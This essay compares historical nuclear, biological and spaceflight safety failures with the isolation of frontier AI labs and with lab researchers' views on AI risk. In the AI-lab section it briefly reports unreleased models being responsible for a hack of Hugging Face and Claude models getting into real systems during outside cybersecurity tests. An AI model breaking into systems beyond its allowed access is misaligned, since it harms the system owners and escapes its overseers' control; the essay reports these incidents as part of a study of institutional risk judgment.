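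The products of fusion heat other nuclei, which pass energy to electrons by colliding with them. Electrons give off radiation when nuclei deflect them, and this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The calculated energy loss was larger than the gain from fusion at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but even just above 10 MeV the loss was 1.6 times the gain.

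No bomb could come close to producing such conditions. To keep the reaction going, it would have to heat a sphere of air about 57 meters in radius, containing about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so heating the nuclei alone would take 6 × 10³² MeV. Fissioning a kilogram of plutonium releases about 4.5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so the bomb would have to fission about 1,300 metric tons. The first atomic bomb fissioned little more than a kilogram. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller added that at most about 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air in this way.

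They still could not rule out a more complicated way for the reaction to spread, and they thought further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data. They also warned that even if the reaction stopped after a few hundred meters, the radioactive contamination might be catastrophic worldwide.

Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview, quoted on Physics Forums, that Konopinski's work had settled the question. Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions whether any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The 1946 report contains no probability, only an argument that the loss always exceeds the gain. It appeared a year after the first test, so it cannot show how thorough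 the earlier calculations were.

The physicists nevertheless handled the question well. Teller, who had raised the fear, helped to refute it, and Bethe had the skill to check the argument himself. The assumptions overstated the danger by so much that a mistake in any one of them was unlikely to reverse the conclusion.

The planners of Mike, the first full-scale test of a hydrogen bomb design, took similar care in 1952, when they feared that the blast might set off an underwater landslide and a tsunami. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) describes a meeting in Chicago at which Graves and others consulted oceanographers and soil experts from outside the weapons program. The experts thought a tsunami unlikely but advised precautions and a plan for warning populated areas, and the test caused no tsunami.

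### Two deaths from one plutonium core

The core of an early bomb was a ball of plutonium slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction by itself. Some materials reflect escaping neutrons back into the plutonium, and Los Alamos physicists built up these reflectors around a core by hand to see how close it was to the critical point. If they went too far, the core gave off a burst of radiation.

On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian dropped a tungsten carbide block while building a reflector around a core, and the core briefly went critical. He died nearly a month later, according to The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016). The laboratory had already had two warnings that year, the February and June accidents at Los Alamos listed in *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000).

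Louis Slotin had seen what happened to Daghlian. On May 21, 1946, he was demonstrating an experiment with the same core, using a hollow half-sphere of beryllium as the upper reflector. Spacers usually kept the halves apart, but Slotin liked to remove them and hold the gap open with a screwdriver, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014). The screwdriver slipped. The Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* reports that one witness saw a blue light and felt intense heat before Slotin knocked the assembly apart with his hands.

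Kunkle and Ristvet put Slotin's dose at about 2,100 rem, several times the dose that is usually fatal, and he died nine days later. Graves, standing just behind him, received about 360 rem and survived.

Slotin was well informed, and Enrico Fermi had told him he would be "dead within a year" if he went on working that way. Habit is a more likely explanation for the laboratory's methods than wartime haste, which The New Yorker blames, because both accidents happened after Japan had agreed to surrender. Each time the screwdriver held, the method seemed safer than it was.

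Los Alamos stopped this work after Slotin's death, and its physicists later ran such experiments by remote control from a quarter of a mile away. More unplanned bursts occurred, and the operator exclaimed "a disaster!" during the first, but the distance protected everyone.

Workers at an ordinary business could develop the same kind of habit. In 1964, operators at United Nuclear, a licensed commercial plant, were cleaning traces of uranium out of a solvent by shaking it in narrow bottles. On July 16 a supervisor let one of them use a much wider tank, as long as the solution was very weak. The plant's license did not cover the cleaning process. Eight days later, an operator mistook a correctly labeled bottle of concentrated solution for the weak kind and poured it into the tank. McLaughlin and colleagues report that he received about 10,000 rad, roughly five times Slotin's dose, and died 49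 hours later.

Staff at a closed site could contain an accident well. In December 1965, workers at Mayak, the secret Soviet plutonium complex in the Urals, confused two batch numbers and loaded a vessel with more than seven times its uranium limit. Alarms sounded, and everyone evacuated to an underground tunnel. A recovery team ended the reaction after eleven bursts by dropping a ball of cadmium foil, which absorbs neutrons, into the vessel. Nobody received more than about 0.3 rem.

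McLaughlin and colleagues count 22 criticality accidents in processing plants worldwide through 1999, 13 of them at Russian sites. The count doesn't adjust for how much material each country handled, so it does not show that Soviet workers were more careless. But secrecy stopped the Soviet Union and the United States from learning from each other's accidents. The Soviet plant at Mayak had three before the first American one, at Oak Ridge in June 1958. American researchers published a review of accidents in 1967 to help prevent more, but it did not include the full Russian record until 2000.

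### Fallout from the first test

The Army tested the first atomic bomb, code-named Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. An official study quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) found that nobody had warned the residents beforehand, told them about the health hazards afterward or evacuated them. In some public areas, exposure rates were 10,000 times higher than current rules allow.

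The Army told newspapers that an ammunition magazine had blown up and that nobody was hurt. It added that it might want to move a few civilians from their homes because of gas shells in the magazine. Officials had prepared a false reason for an evacuation, so they had foreseen at least some danger to people living nearby.

Louis Hempelmann, who ran the health group at Los Alamos, later said that some people had probably received too much radiation, but that neither they nor the laboratory could prove it, "so we just assumed that we got away with it." The source for the quotation is Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety, which campaigns on behalf of people living near the laboratory, but it fits what the official study found.

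In 2020, 75 years after the test, the National Cancer Institute projected between 290 and 1,000 additional cancers from it, mostly of the thyroid, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Five counties accounted for more than 70 percent of them, according to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents. The range is wide because the researchers had to reconstruct doses from sparse measurements and models. They relied partly on interviews with 11 older residents to learn what people ate and how they lived in 1945, according to Medical Xpress (2020).

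### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, an American task force exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives its yield as 15 megatons, two and a half times the 6 megatons its planners had estimated. The fuel was lithium deuteride, in which 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers had not realized how much this fuel would add to the yield.

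Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the yield was not the main reason fallout reached inhabited islands. They worked for Los Alamos and a Defense Department agency and often defend the task force, but documents support this point. On February 18, the designers had told Graves, the scientific director, that the yield might be as high as 15 megatons. A 7-megaton test that April also produced an enormous cloud, so a test at the expected yield would probably have contaminated the islands too.

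The larger mistake was a theory about fallout that grew out of Mike, the 1952 test. Before Mike, the planners moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship as a precaution. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons, but researchers could later account for only about 5 percent of the radioactive debris. Many concluded that the rest had risen into the stratosphere and would stay there until it was harmless. With budgets tight, the planners of the 1954 tests decided to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders. They treated the missing debris as evidence of safety, although nobody knew where it had gone.

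Some insiders had doubts. Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft sampling Mike's cloud, reported in 1953 that debris might have fallen from its top. Thomas Shipman, the head of the Los Alamos health division, wrote that nobody could ever be certain the fallout would miss inhabited islands. The planners widened their safety margins, for example by allowing for 12 hours of significant fallout instead of 6. But they calculated the danger area from a column of debris 15 miles wide, and the real cloud spread to about 100 miles.

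Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was reaching uninhabited islands in Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. An automatic monitor at an American weather station on nearby Rongerik went off its scale that afternoon, but the commanders doubted the reading, partly because of a mistaken report from an aircraft. Requests for two survey flights then sat in the flagship's radio room for about 12 hours. Kunkle and Ristvet give the approximate doses of external radiation:

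| Place | People | Last departure after the blast | Dose (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongerik (American servicemen) | 28 | 34 hours | 78 |
| Rongelap Island | 64 | 53 hours | 130 |
| Ailinginae (fishing party from Rongelap) | 18 | 59 hours | 80 |
| Utirik | 154 | 78 hours | 17 |
| Ailuk | about 400 | Not evacuated | 13 |

The task force's limit for its own staff was 3.9 roentgens (about 3.9 rem of gamma radiation), or 7.8 with special permission. The commanders knew that people on Ailuk would exceed the limit and had two ships available to fetch them, but left them there. They may have feared accidents, since moving people through the surf at Utirik had been dangerous. Kunkle and Ristvet still think the decision was arguably wrong, because the people of Ailuk, unlike the airmen who volunteered to sample the clouds, had not accepted the risk and could also swallow fallout with their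 food and water.

Nobody had told the Marshallese what to do about fallout. On Rongelap, a health practitioner named Jabwe worked out on his own, without instruments, that the powder falling on the island might be dangerous. He closed the wells and cisterns and told people not to drink from them. The task force's doctors later advised that the Rongelap people should receive no more radiation for at least 12 years. Officials took them home after three years, when the radiation outdoors was still about eight times the normal level.

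The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, which was outside the zone the United States had closed to shipping. The task force had drawn this zone mainly to keep foreign observers away, so being outside it did not guarantee safety. The boat sailed home with its 23 crew members contaminated, and the task force learned of them only from press reports on March 16. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American doctors blamed his death more on his treatment, which he needed only because of the fallout, than on the radiation.

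### Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk

On September 29, 1957, a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at Mayak after its cooling system failed. People call it the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town, because the closed city beside the plant was not on public maps. Most of the waste landed near the tank, but about a tenth of it drifted northeast over farms and villages.

Soviet authorities took more than a week to move about 1,150 people out of the worst-hit villages. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimated their average dose at about 500 millisieverts, or 50 rem. Officials moved roughly 9,000 more people over the next year and a half, many of whom ate contaminated food until they left. The villagers did not know what had happened, so they could not decide to leave or to stop eating what they grew. The emigrant biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in a British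 magazine in 1976, but the Soviet government did not acknowledge it until 1989.

Secrecy had a similar effect at Sverdlovsk, a large industrial city in the same region. On April 2, 1979, a military laboratory there released anthrax spores into the air. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, Matthew Meselson and colleagues identified 77 patients, 66 of whom died. Most of the patients had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

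Local doctors did not know the cause until an autopsy pointed to anthrax on April 10. People who have inhaled spores may not fall ill for weeks, and antibiotics can protect them in the meantime, so a warning on the first day would probably have saved lives. Even after the diagnosis, officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took medical records. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

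In both cases, people who knew about the danger hid it from those exposed to it. Neither case shows that secrecy caused the original failure, since cooling systems also break down in open factories and the Sverdlovsk release reportedly began with a missing filter.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch for about nine years. Her account is a useful comparison with the closed sites because NASA was neither remote nor secret, and the launch was televised.

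The space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping at the joints. The night before the launch, engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

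Vaughan found in the records that the actions she had thought were violations followed NASA's own rules. She had first assumed that managers broke safety rules to keep to the schedule, and she told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that this assumption was "a tremendous mistake". Engineers had known for years that the joints did not work as designed. After each flight they examined the damage, made a repair and judged the remaining risk acceptable, and the shuttle kept returning safely. The launch looked reckless to outsiders, but it resembled earlier decisions that everyone involved had come to see as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

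Her explanation depends on a long run of small exceptions, each of which makes the next one easier to accept. Unlike the groupthink readings of the launch, it does not require a close-knit group that silences doubters.

NASA did share one weakness with closed sites. Vaughan, who began her project as a paper on secrecy in organizations, used the term "structural secrecy" for the ways an organization's structure keeps its members from knowing and understanding things. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) summarizes this part of her argument as knowledge scattered among separate units. The result resembles compartmentation, though no security rule required it. Critics of compartmentation could therefore cite Challenger as evidence.

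### Did isolation cause the errors?

People at NASA and the uranium plant misjudged danger without being isolated, and the work on atmospheric ignition shows that isolation did not always lead to misjudgment. Familiarity with the danger explains more of the difference than isolation does. The physicists could not get used to the danger of igniting the atmosphere because nobody had ever come close to doing it, and they compensated for their ignorance by exaggerating the danger. Slotin and the shuttle engineers had repeatedly taken risks without disaster. The Bravo planners had only one reassuring result, from Mike, but they relied on it too heavily.

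Self-interest may also have helped, since the physicists would have died with everyone else if the air had caught fire. But Slotin risked his own life and still misjudged the danger, so sharing a risk does not guarantee that people will judge it accurately.

Isolation may have contributed to the Bravo mistake. The planning was secret, so few independent scientists could ask where the rest of Mike's debris had gone. But Plank and Shipman had raised doubts from inside the program. An outside critic might have pressed harder, or might have met the same response.

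Isolation had a much clearer effect after things went wrong. Los Alamos could not overlook Slotin's death, and it changed its methods. People living near the Trinity test did not know enough to complain, so the government could overlook them more easily, and it took 75 years to estimate how many of them might develop cancer. Secrecy also left the villagers near Mayak and the people of Sverdlovsk unable to protect themselves.

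Openness allowed a faster investigation of the Challenger disaster. A presidential commission held public hearings within weeks, and the roughly 5,000 pages of testimony later helped Vaughan show where the commission had gone wrong. But publicity did not end the habit. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam broke off its fuel tank and damaged a wing. Vaughan worked on the staff of that investigation, and its report echoed the findings on Challenger. At a NASA lunch afterward, a woman told her in tears that she couldn't believe they had done this again.

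## How isolated frontier AI labs are

Frontier AI labs are more isolated than NASA was when it accepted a dangerous shuttle booster joint under the scrutiny of Congress and the press, but less isolated than Los Alamos, which made its mistakes in secret. The public uses the labs' products, but outsiders rarely get to examine their newest models. Reporters have learned far more about OpenAI and Anthropic than about Google DeepMind or the Chinese companies, so most of the evidence comes from those two.

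### Remoteness and secrecy

Frontier AI labs are hardly remote, and their employees can easily meet people outside the industry. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists an address on Market Street in the middle of San Francisco. OpenAI has its headquarters in the same city.

Secrecy limits what lab employees may say. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026), Mills reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold. More than two dozen sources described debates about whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. Outsiders know these models mostly by their results. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians anywhere can check the proof, but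 they cannot learn from it how the model behaves with a different task and access to a computer network.

A model can do harm before its release. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that labs had often not deployed safeguards on the models they used internally. Internal use, which customers cannot see, is also likely to grow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to use its models to help build better ones.

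People outside the labs also complain that they can see less of the research. After a meeting of AI researchers in San Francisco in mid-2026, Konwinski argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a few companies now decide which parts of the technology stay visible, and that scientists can reach the frontier only by joining them. "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction," he wrote, which is close to Janis's argument about insulation, applied to a whole field. Heath (2026) found the same worry throughout the meeting in *The AI frontier is closing*. Konwinski's institute convened the meeting, and he was seeking support for a publicly funded alternative to the labs. Neither he nor Heath counted published papers, so their evidence shows more about what people in the field believe than about how far publication has fallen.

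The labs' secrets also leak. In March 2026, Nolan found that Anthropic had left information in an unsecured data store about a coming model and a private retreat for chief executives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*). Anthropic then confirmed that the model existed and that some customers were already testing it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*).

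### Compartmentation

The clearest evidence of compartmentation concerns OpenAI. In July 2025 the Financial Times described a policy called "information tenting", under which employees could see only the projects they had clearance for. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* summarizes the report. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection and used biometric checks to restrict access to parts of its offices.

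OpenAI had applied tenting to o1, a model it developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, and that others had to keep quiet or go elsewhere. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Leo Szilard had made a similar complaint at the Met Lab.

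OpenAI said it had not tightened security in response to any particular incident. But OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that, according to a person close to the security team, the company had become "much more rigorous" because of DeepSeek, a Chinese company it suspected of training models on the outputs of OpenAI's. Either way, the rules served to keep technology from rivals and spies, which was also General Groves's main reason for compartmentation.

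All these accounts depend on a single newspaper report, and OpenAI has since refined the policy. They show that tenting annoyed people and slowed them down, but not that it made the company's decisions worse.

Anthropic seems to allow more internal discussion than OpenAI. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why are top AI researchers defecting from their own companies?"), by the Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026), retells New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One of them, Jacob Coxon, said that Anthropic employees debated a great deal and wrote essays to argue their positions. If he is right, Anthropic resembles Los Alamos, where scientists talked fairly freely inside the fence, and OpenAI resembles the more divided Met Lab. Defenders of seclusion would then expect Anthropic to make better technical decisions. But Coxon worked there for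 only four months, and his account does not cover what teams may have kept from each other.

### Social enclosure

There is little evidence for popular accounts of the AI industry as a close-knit world of shared houses and mutual friends in San Francisco. A Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima traces the rivalry between the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic to a group house on Delano Avenue in 2016. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, lived there with his sister Daniela, now its president. They founded the company five years later, and their time in the house doesn't show how their employees live.

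Some people in the AI industry have friends and partners outside it. Casey Newton, a journalist who covers AI companies, opens *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) by disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Such a relationship could give an employee a critical listener at home, or it could make that listener less critical, and the disclosure alone doesn't show which.

To find out whether a lab's employees are socially enclosed, a researcher would need to ask a sample of them who they live with, where their closest friends work and who they would turn to in trouble. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in June 2026, a small number compared with the population of the San Francisco Bay Area, but they could still spend their evenings with each other.

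The evidence of cohesion at work is somewhat better. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff called themselves "ants" and would readily move to less prestigious or less interesting jobs if the mission required it. According to Fortune, Amodei said in February 2026 that he spent a third, perhaps 40 percent, of his time on the company's culture, which includes keeping everyone working toward the same mission. Janis thought this kind of cohesion was necessary for groupthink, and colleagues can have it without living together.

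Employees may also get much of their standing from the lab. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, recalled a researcher telling him that he was now nothing and asking who would protect him. Another former employee, as 不懂经 retells it, compared leaving to giving up citizenship. Both had already left when they spoke, and people who found leaving easy are less likely to describe it to a magazine.

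### Costly exit

Leaving a frontier lab can mean giving up a great deal of money. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. Fortune reported that the listing would make the average employee worth more than $40 million, and at least 400 early hires worth $100 million or more. The early hires raise the average. If the company still had 2,500 employees with an average of exactly $40 million, and the 400 had exactly $100 million each, the other 2,100 would average about $29 million.

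Unvested equity keeps people from leaving, because they forfeit those shares if they go too soon. Coxon resigned in September 2026, two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He pointed out that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Employees with vested shares may be rich enough to quit whenever they like once they can sell on the stock market. Until they sell, they have a financial reason to think well of the company's plans, much as Livermore's successive views on testing suited its budget.

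Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign a promise not to disparage the company if they wanted to keep equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused to sign but was still able to keep his equity. After journalists reported this condition, OpenAI dropped it and released most former employees from the promise. Weeks later, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning about AI, as Burga reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (2024). A former employee can now criticize OpenAI without losing shares, but may still have to keep technical secrets.

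In China, leaving a lab may also mean losing the freedom to travel. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek has required employees to hand over their passports, and that the government has unofficially advised AI specialists to avoid the United States and allied countries. These limits resemble Soviet practice more than that of San Francisco labs, though DeepSeek's staff live in ordinary cities. DeepSeek is also less secretive than its American rivals in that it lets anyone download the finished R1 model. Foreign researchers may therefore find it easier to examine a Chinese colleague's work, even if meeting that colleague is harder.

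### What ties the labs to outsiders

Unlike the weapons laboratories, AI companies have millions of customers who can complain. In 2026, Anthropic introduced a policy that could quietly worsen its product's answers when users seemed to be training competing systems. According to Konwinski, Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected that the company was changing the model's behavior without telling anyone. The criticism worked because it concerned a product that outsiders used, and outsiders can't object in this way to a model they have never heard of.

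Some AI companies also use their rivals' products. Meta's engineers write software with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, although Mann's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* reports that Meta has limited how they use these tools to build its own replacements. A company whose engineers use a competitor's model every day would find it hard to believe, without evidence, that its own is better.

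Staff also carry knowledge between companies. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026, and Jeff Wu made the same move in 2024 after six years at OpenAI. Wu thought OpenAI justified the race by stressing the benefits of AI and playing down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic justified it by stressing the danger and the irresponsibility of its competitors. Employees who have heard both arguments are less likely to find either one obviously right. But people who move between labs have mostly had similar training and already accept building advanced AI as a reasonable job, so they add less variety of opinion than someone from another profession would.

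Anthropic brought several dozen religious scholars to confidential meetings about the moral character of its models and required them to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to New York Times reporting that 不懂经 summarizes. Several left without knowing how their views would affect decisions, and the company would not explain how it used what it learned. The Catholic writer Luke Burgis declined to attend because he suspected that Anthropic wanted religious credibility for a direction it had already chosen. Inviting outsiders does little for a group's judgment if its members are free to ignore them. Kennedy, for example, let Senator Fulbright speak against the Bay of Pigs plan and then moved on without a discussion.

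Outside testers see more of the models, but the companies set the terms. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests in 2026 after Claude models got into real systems during testing, then resumed them with stricter requirements for testers and closer monitoring, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

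Janis applied the idea of insulation to the group that makes the decisions, so contact between ordinary staff and outsiders may not help much if leaders hear little of it. Anthropic has tried to put outsiders near the top through a trust that generally elects most of its directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. But the founders control 50.1 percent of shareholder votes on other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, and Anthropic replied that it might slow down even at a cost.

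### The Manhattan Project as a comparison

The wartime laboratories provide a rough scale for judging the AI companies:

| Place | Remoteness | Secrecy | Compartmentation | Social enclosure | Costly exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime Los Alamos | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Chicago Met Lab | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Partly |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Unclear | Unknown | Partly |
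| DeepSeek | No | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, if the reports are right |

OpenAI's row is closest to that of the Met Lab, where scientists protested most in 1945. But the Met Lab had finished its main work by then, while the AI companies are racing each other. AI employees also have more ways to object. Dozens of people who know about an unreleased model can describe it to a reporter, whereas Szilard sent his petition through official channels and the government kept it secret for years.

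The value of the Manhattan Project as a comparison is disputed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that AI is harder to detect, that private companies develop it, that people disagree about its dangers, and that nobody can predict its course with confidence. Hatz answers that the comparison is often useful even without a close resemblance. It gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry and examples of policies that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals seem possible because governments once took similar ones seriously.

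Most of this dispute concerns treaties and controls, so it bears only partly on judgment inside a laboratory. The objection that AI has many uses does matter here, because those uses bring in customers, which Los Alamos never had. Other differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter less, because scientists who may not discuss their work can lose outside criticism whatever they are building.

In a work Hatz reviewed, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. They concluded that secrecy can severely damage an organization's deliberation and the trust that cooperation requires.

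Konwinski prefers to compare AI with railroads, electricity and the internet, which reordered society around new infrastructure. That comparison is more useful for understanding who will hold power than how the people building the technology think.

### Proposals for secured national projects

Some people want to make AI research much more like the Manhattan Project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, gradually take in more of the largest training runs, and concentrate them at facilities with extensive security controls. Belfield thinks this arrangement would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large companies or a single country.

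Belfield's argument rests partly on how vulnerable the companies are to theft. He cites RAND's five-level security scale and writes that in 2024 no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. He also assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous computing facilities, and concedes that his proposals would be much less appealing otherwise.

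Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a legal route to similar secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act lets the American government classify sensitive nuclear research, and Congress could pass a similar law for AI. Agencies could then classify work done outside the government, and researchers who published it would face the same consequences as for publishing other classified information. Courts would probably treat this as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and presume it violated the First Amendment. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher consider the policy legally workable but do not say lawmakers should prioritize it.

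Either proposal would probably add forms of isolation that American labs now lack or have only in part. Classification would back company secrecy with criminal law and make compartmentation much stricter, since staff would need clearances. It would also introduce the effect Daniel Ellsberg described, in which people with clearances stop listening to those without them. Leaving would become harder because researchers could not show new employers their classified work, as Livermore staff found. Academic critics would lose access to much of the work they criticize.

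How remote and socially isolated a national AI project was would depend on where it put its facilities. Belfield estimates that a training run in 2030 could require five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses, so the computers might have to be far from San Francisco. The researchers could stay in the city unless security rules required them to work beside the computers. Staff at the Livermore laboratory have done secret work while living in ordinary towns since 1952, so a national project would not have to build an isolated town like Los Alamos.

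Belfield's plan would also bring in some outsiders. Allied governments would take part, as Britain did at Los Alamos. The British visitors there included James Tuck, who introduced explosive lenses, and Joseph Rotblat, who left on principle. Belfield also wants independent assessors to review large training runs. They would need access to everything the project kept secret, a level of access Groves was reluctant to give even his own scientists.

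Evidence is mixed on whether secrecy would achieve its purpose. Before the Manhattan Project began, Szilard persuaded physicists to withhold some of their results. According to a history of classification that Mark and Scher cite, the most important of these was probably a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. But Soviet spies later got into Los Alamos despite its fences. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Hatz also reviews, concludes that an equally guarded AI project would leak its key ideas at a similar rate. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research.

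## How AI lab staff judge risk compared with outsiders

The limited evidence mostly suggests that staff at frontier AI labs worry more about AI than outsiders do, though we would expect the opposite if isolation dulled their sense of danger. Lab staff tend to expect faster progress, they talk about the risks at work, and some think AI could well kill everyone. They also keep building it, which raises a separate question about their moral judgment.

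### Lab researchers and academics

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) make the most direct comparison in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 AI researchers about whether AI will learn to do AI research. If it does, each generation of models could help build a better one, and progress might become too fast for people to follow. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left such labs, nine were academics, and the other five worked at other companies or at nonprofits.

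Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path from existing coding assistants to AI that does research by itself. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell beforehand which ideas will. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one lab researcher expected the change to come gradually. The four people who had left labs held mixed views.

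Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those who worried little were mostly academics, who often expected limits on things like computing power or data to hold automation back.

All the lab researchers said that their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself. One was impressed that leaders raised concerns about it unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. The academics described the subject as closer to a taboo. One PhD student said that anyone who raised such scenarios in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". On this subject, the pressure to conform seems to have been stronger in the universities, although they are much more open than the labs.

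Participants offered several explanations for the gap. People inside the labs had watched the models improve, and remembered confident objections from a few years earlier that had turned out to be wrong. Researchers who already believed in rapid progress tended to leave universities for the labs. Money and careers also mattered, because labs have to impress investors and academics have to satisfy reviewers who reward criticism. Of these explanations, only the staff's direct experience would give outsiders a reason to trust the staff's judgment over their own.

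That experience may become harder to share. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to be released publicly. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 participants expecting labs to keep more of their most advanced systems for themselves.

The study is small and its method has weaknesses. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 (14 percent) agreed to talk. Those who found the subject silly probably declined more often. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations and contacts from a training program for AI safety researchers, which also paid for the study. Field alone sorted the statements into themes, and a second reader might have sorted them differently.

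Anthropic's model Claude then sorted the participants into the categories used to compare labs with universities. A sample of its instructions included the kind of organization each person worked for, so Claude might have classified an ambiguous answer as more confident when it came from a lab. The comparison covered seven lab researchers and nine academics, so misclassifying two or three people could change the result.

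Larger surveys rarely include many lab staff. Of the 272 specialists who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only nine worked for a frontier AI company.

### Who was right about progress

Events since the interviews support the lab researchers' view, at least on the speed of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

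Many of the forecasts were far too low:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | Todd, more bullish than most of a forecasting panel: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above the panel's average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
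| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First AI solution of a famous unsolved mathematics problem | Median of more than 1,000 published AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

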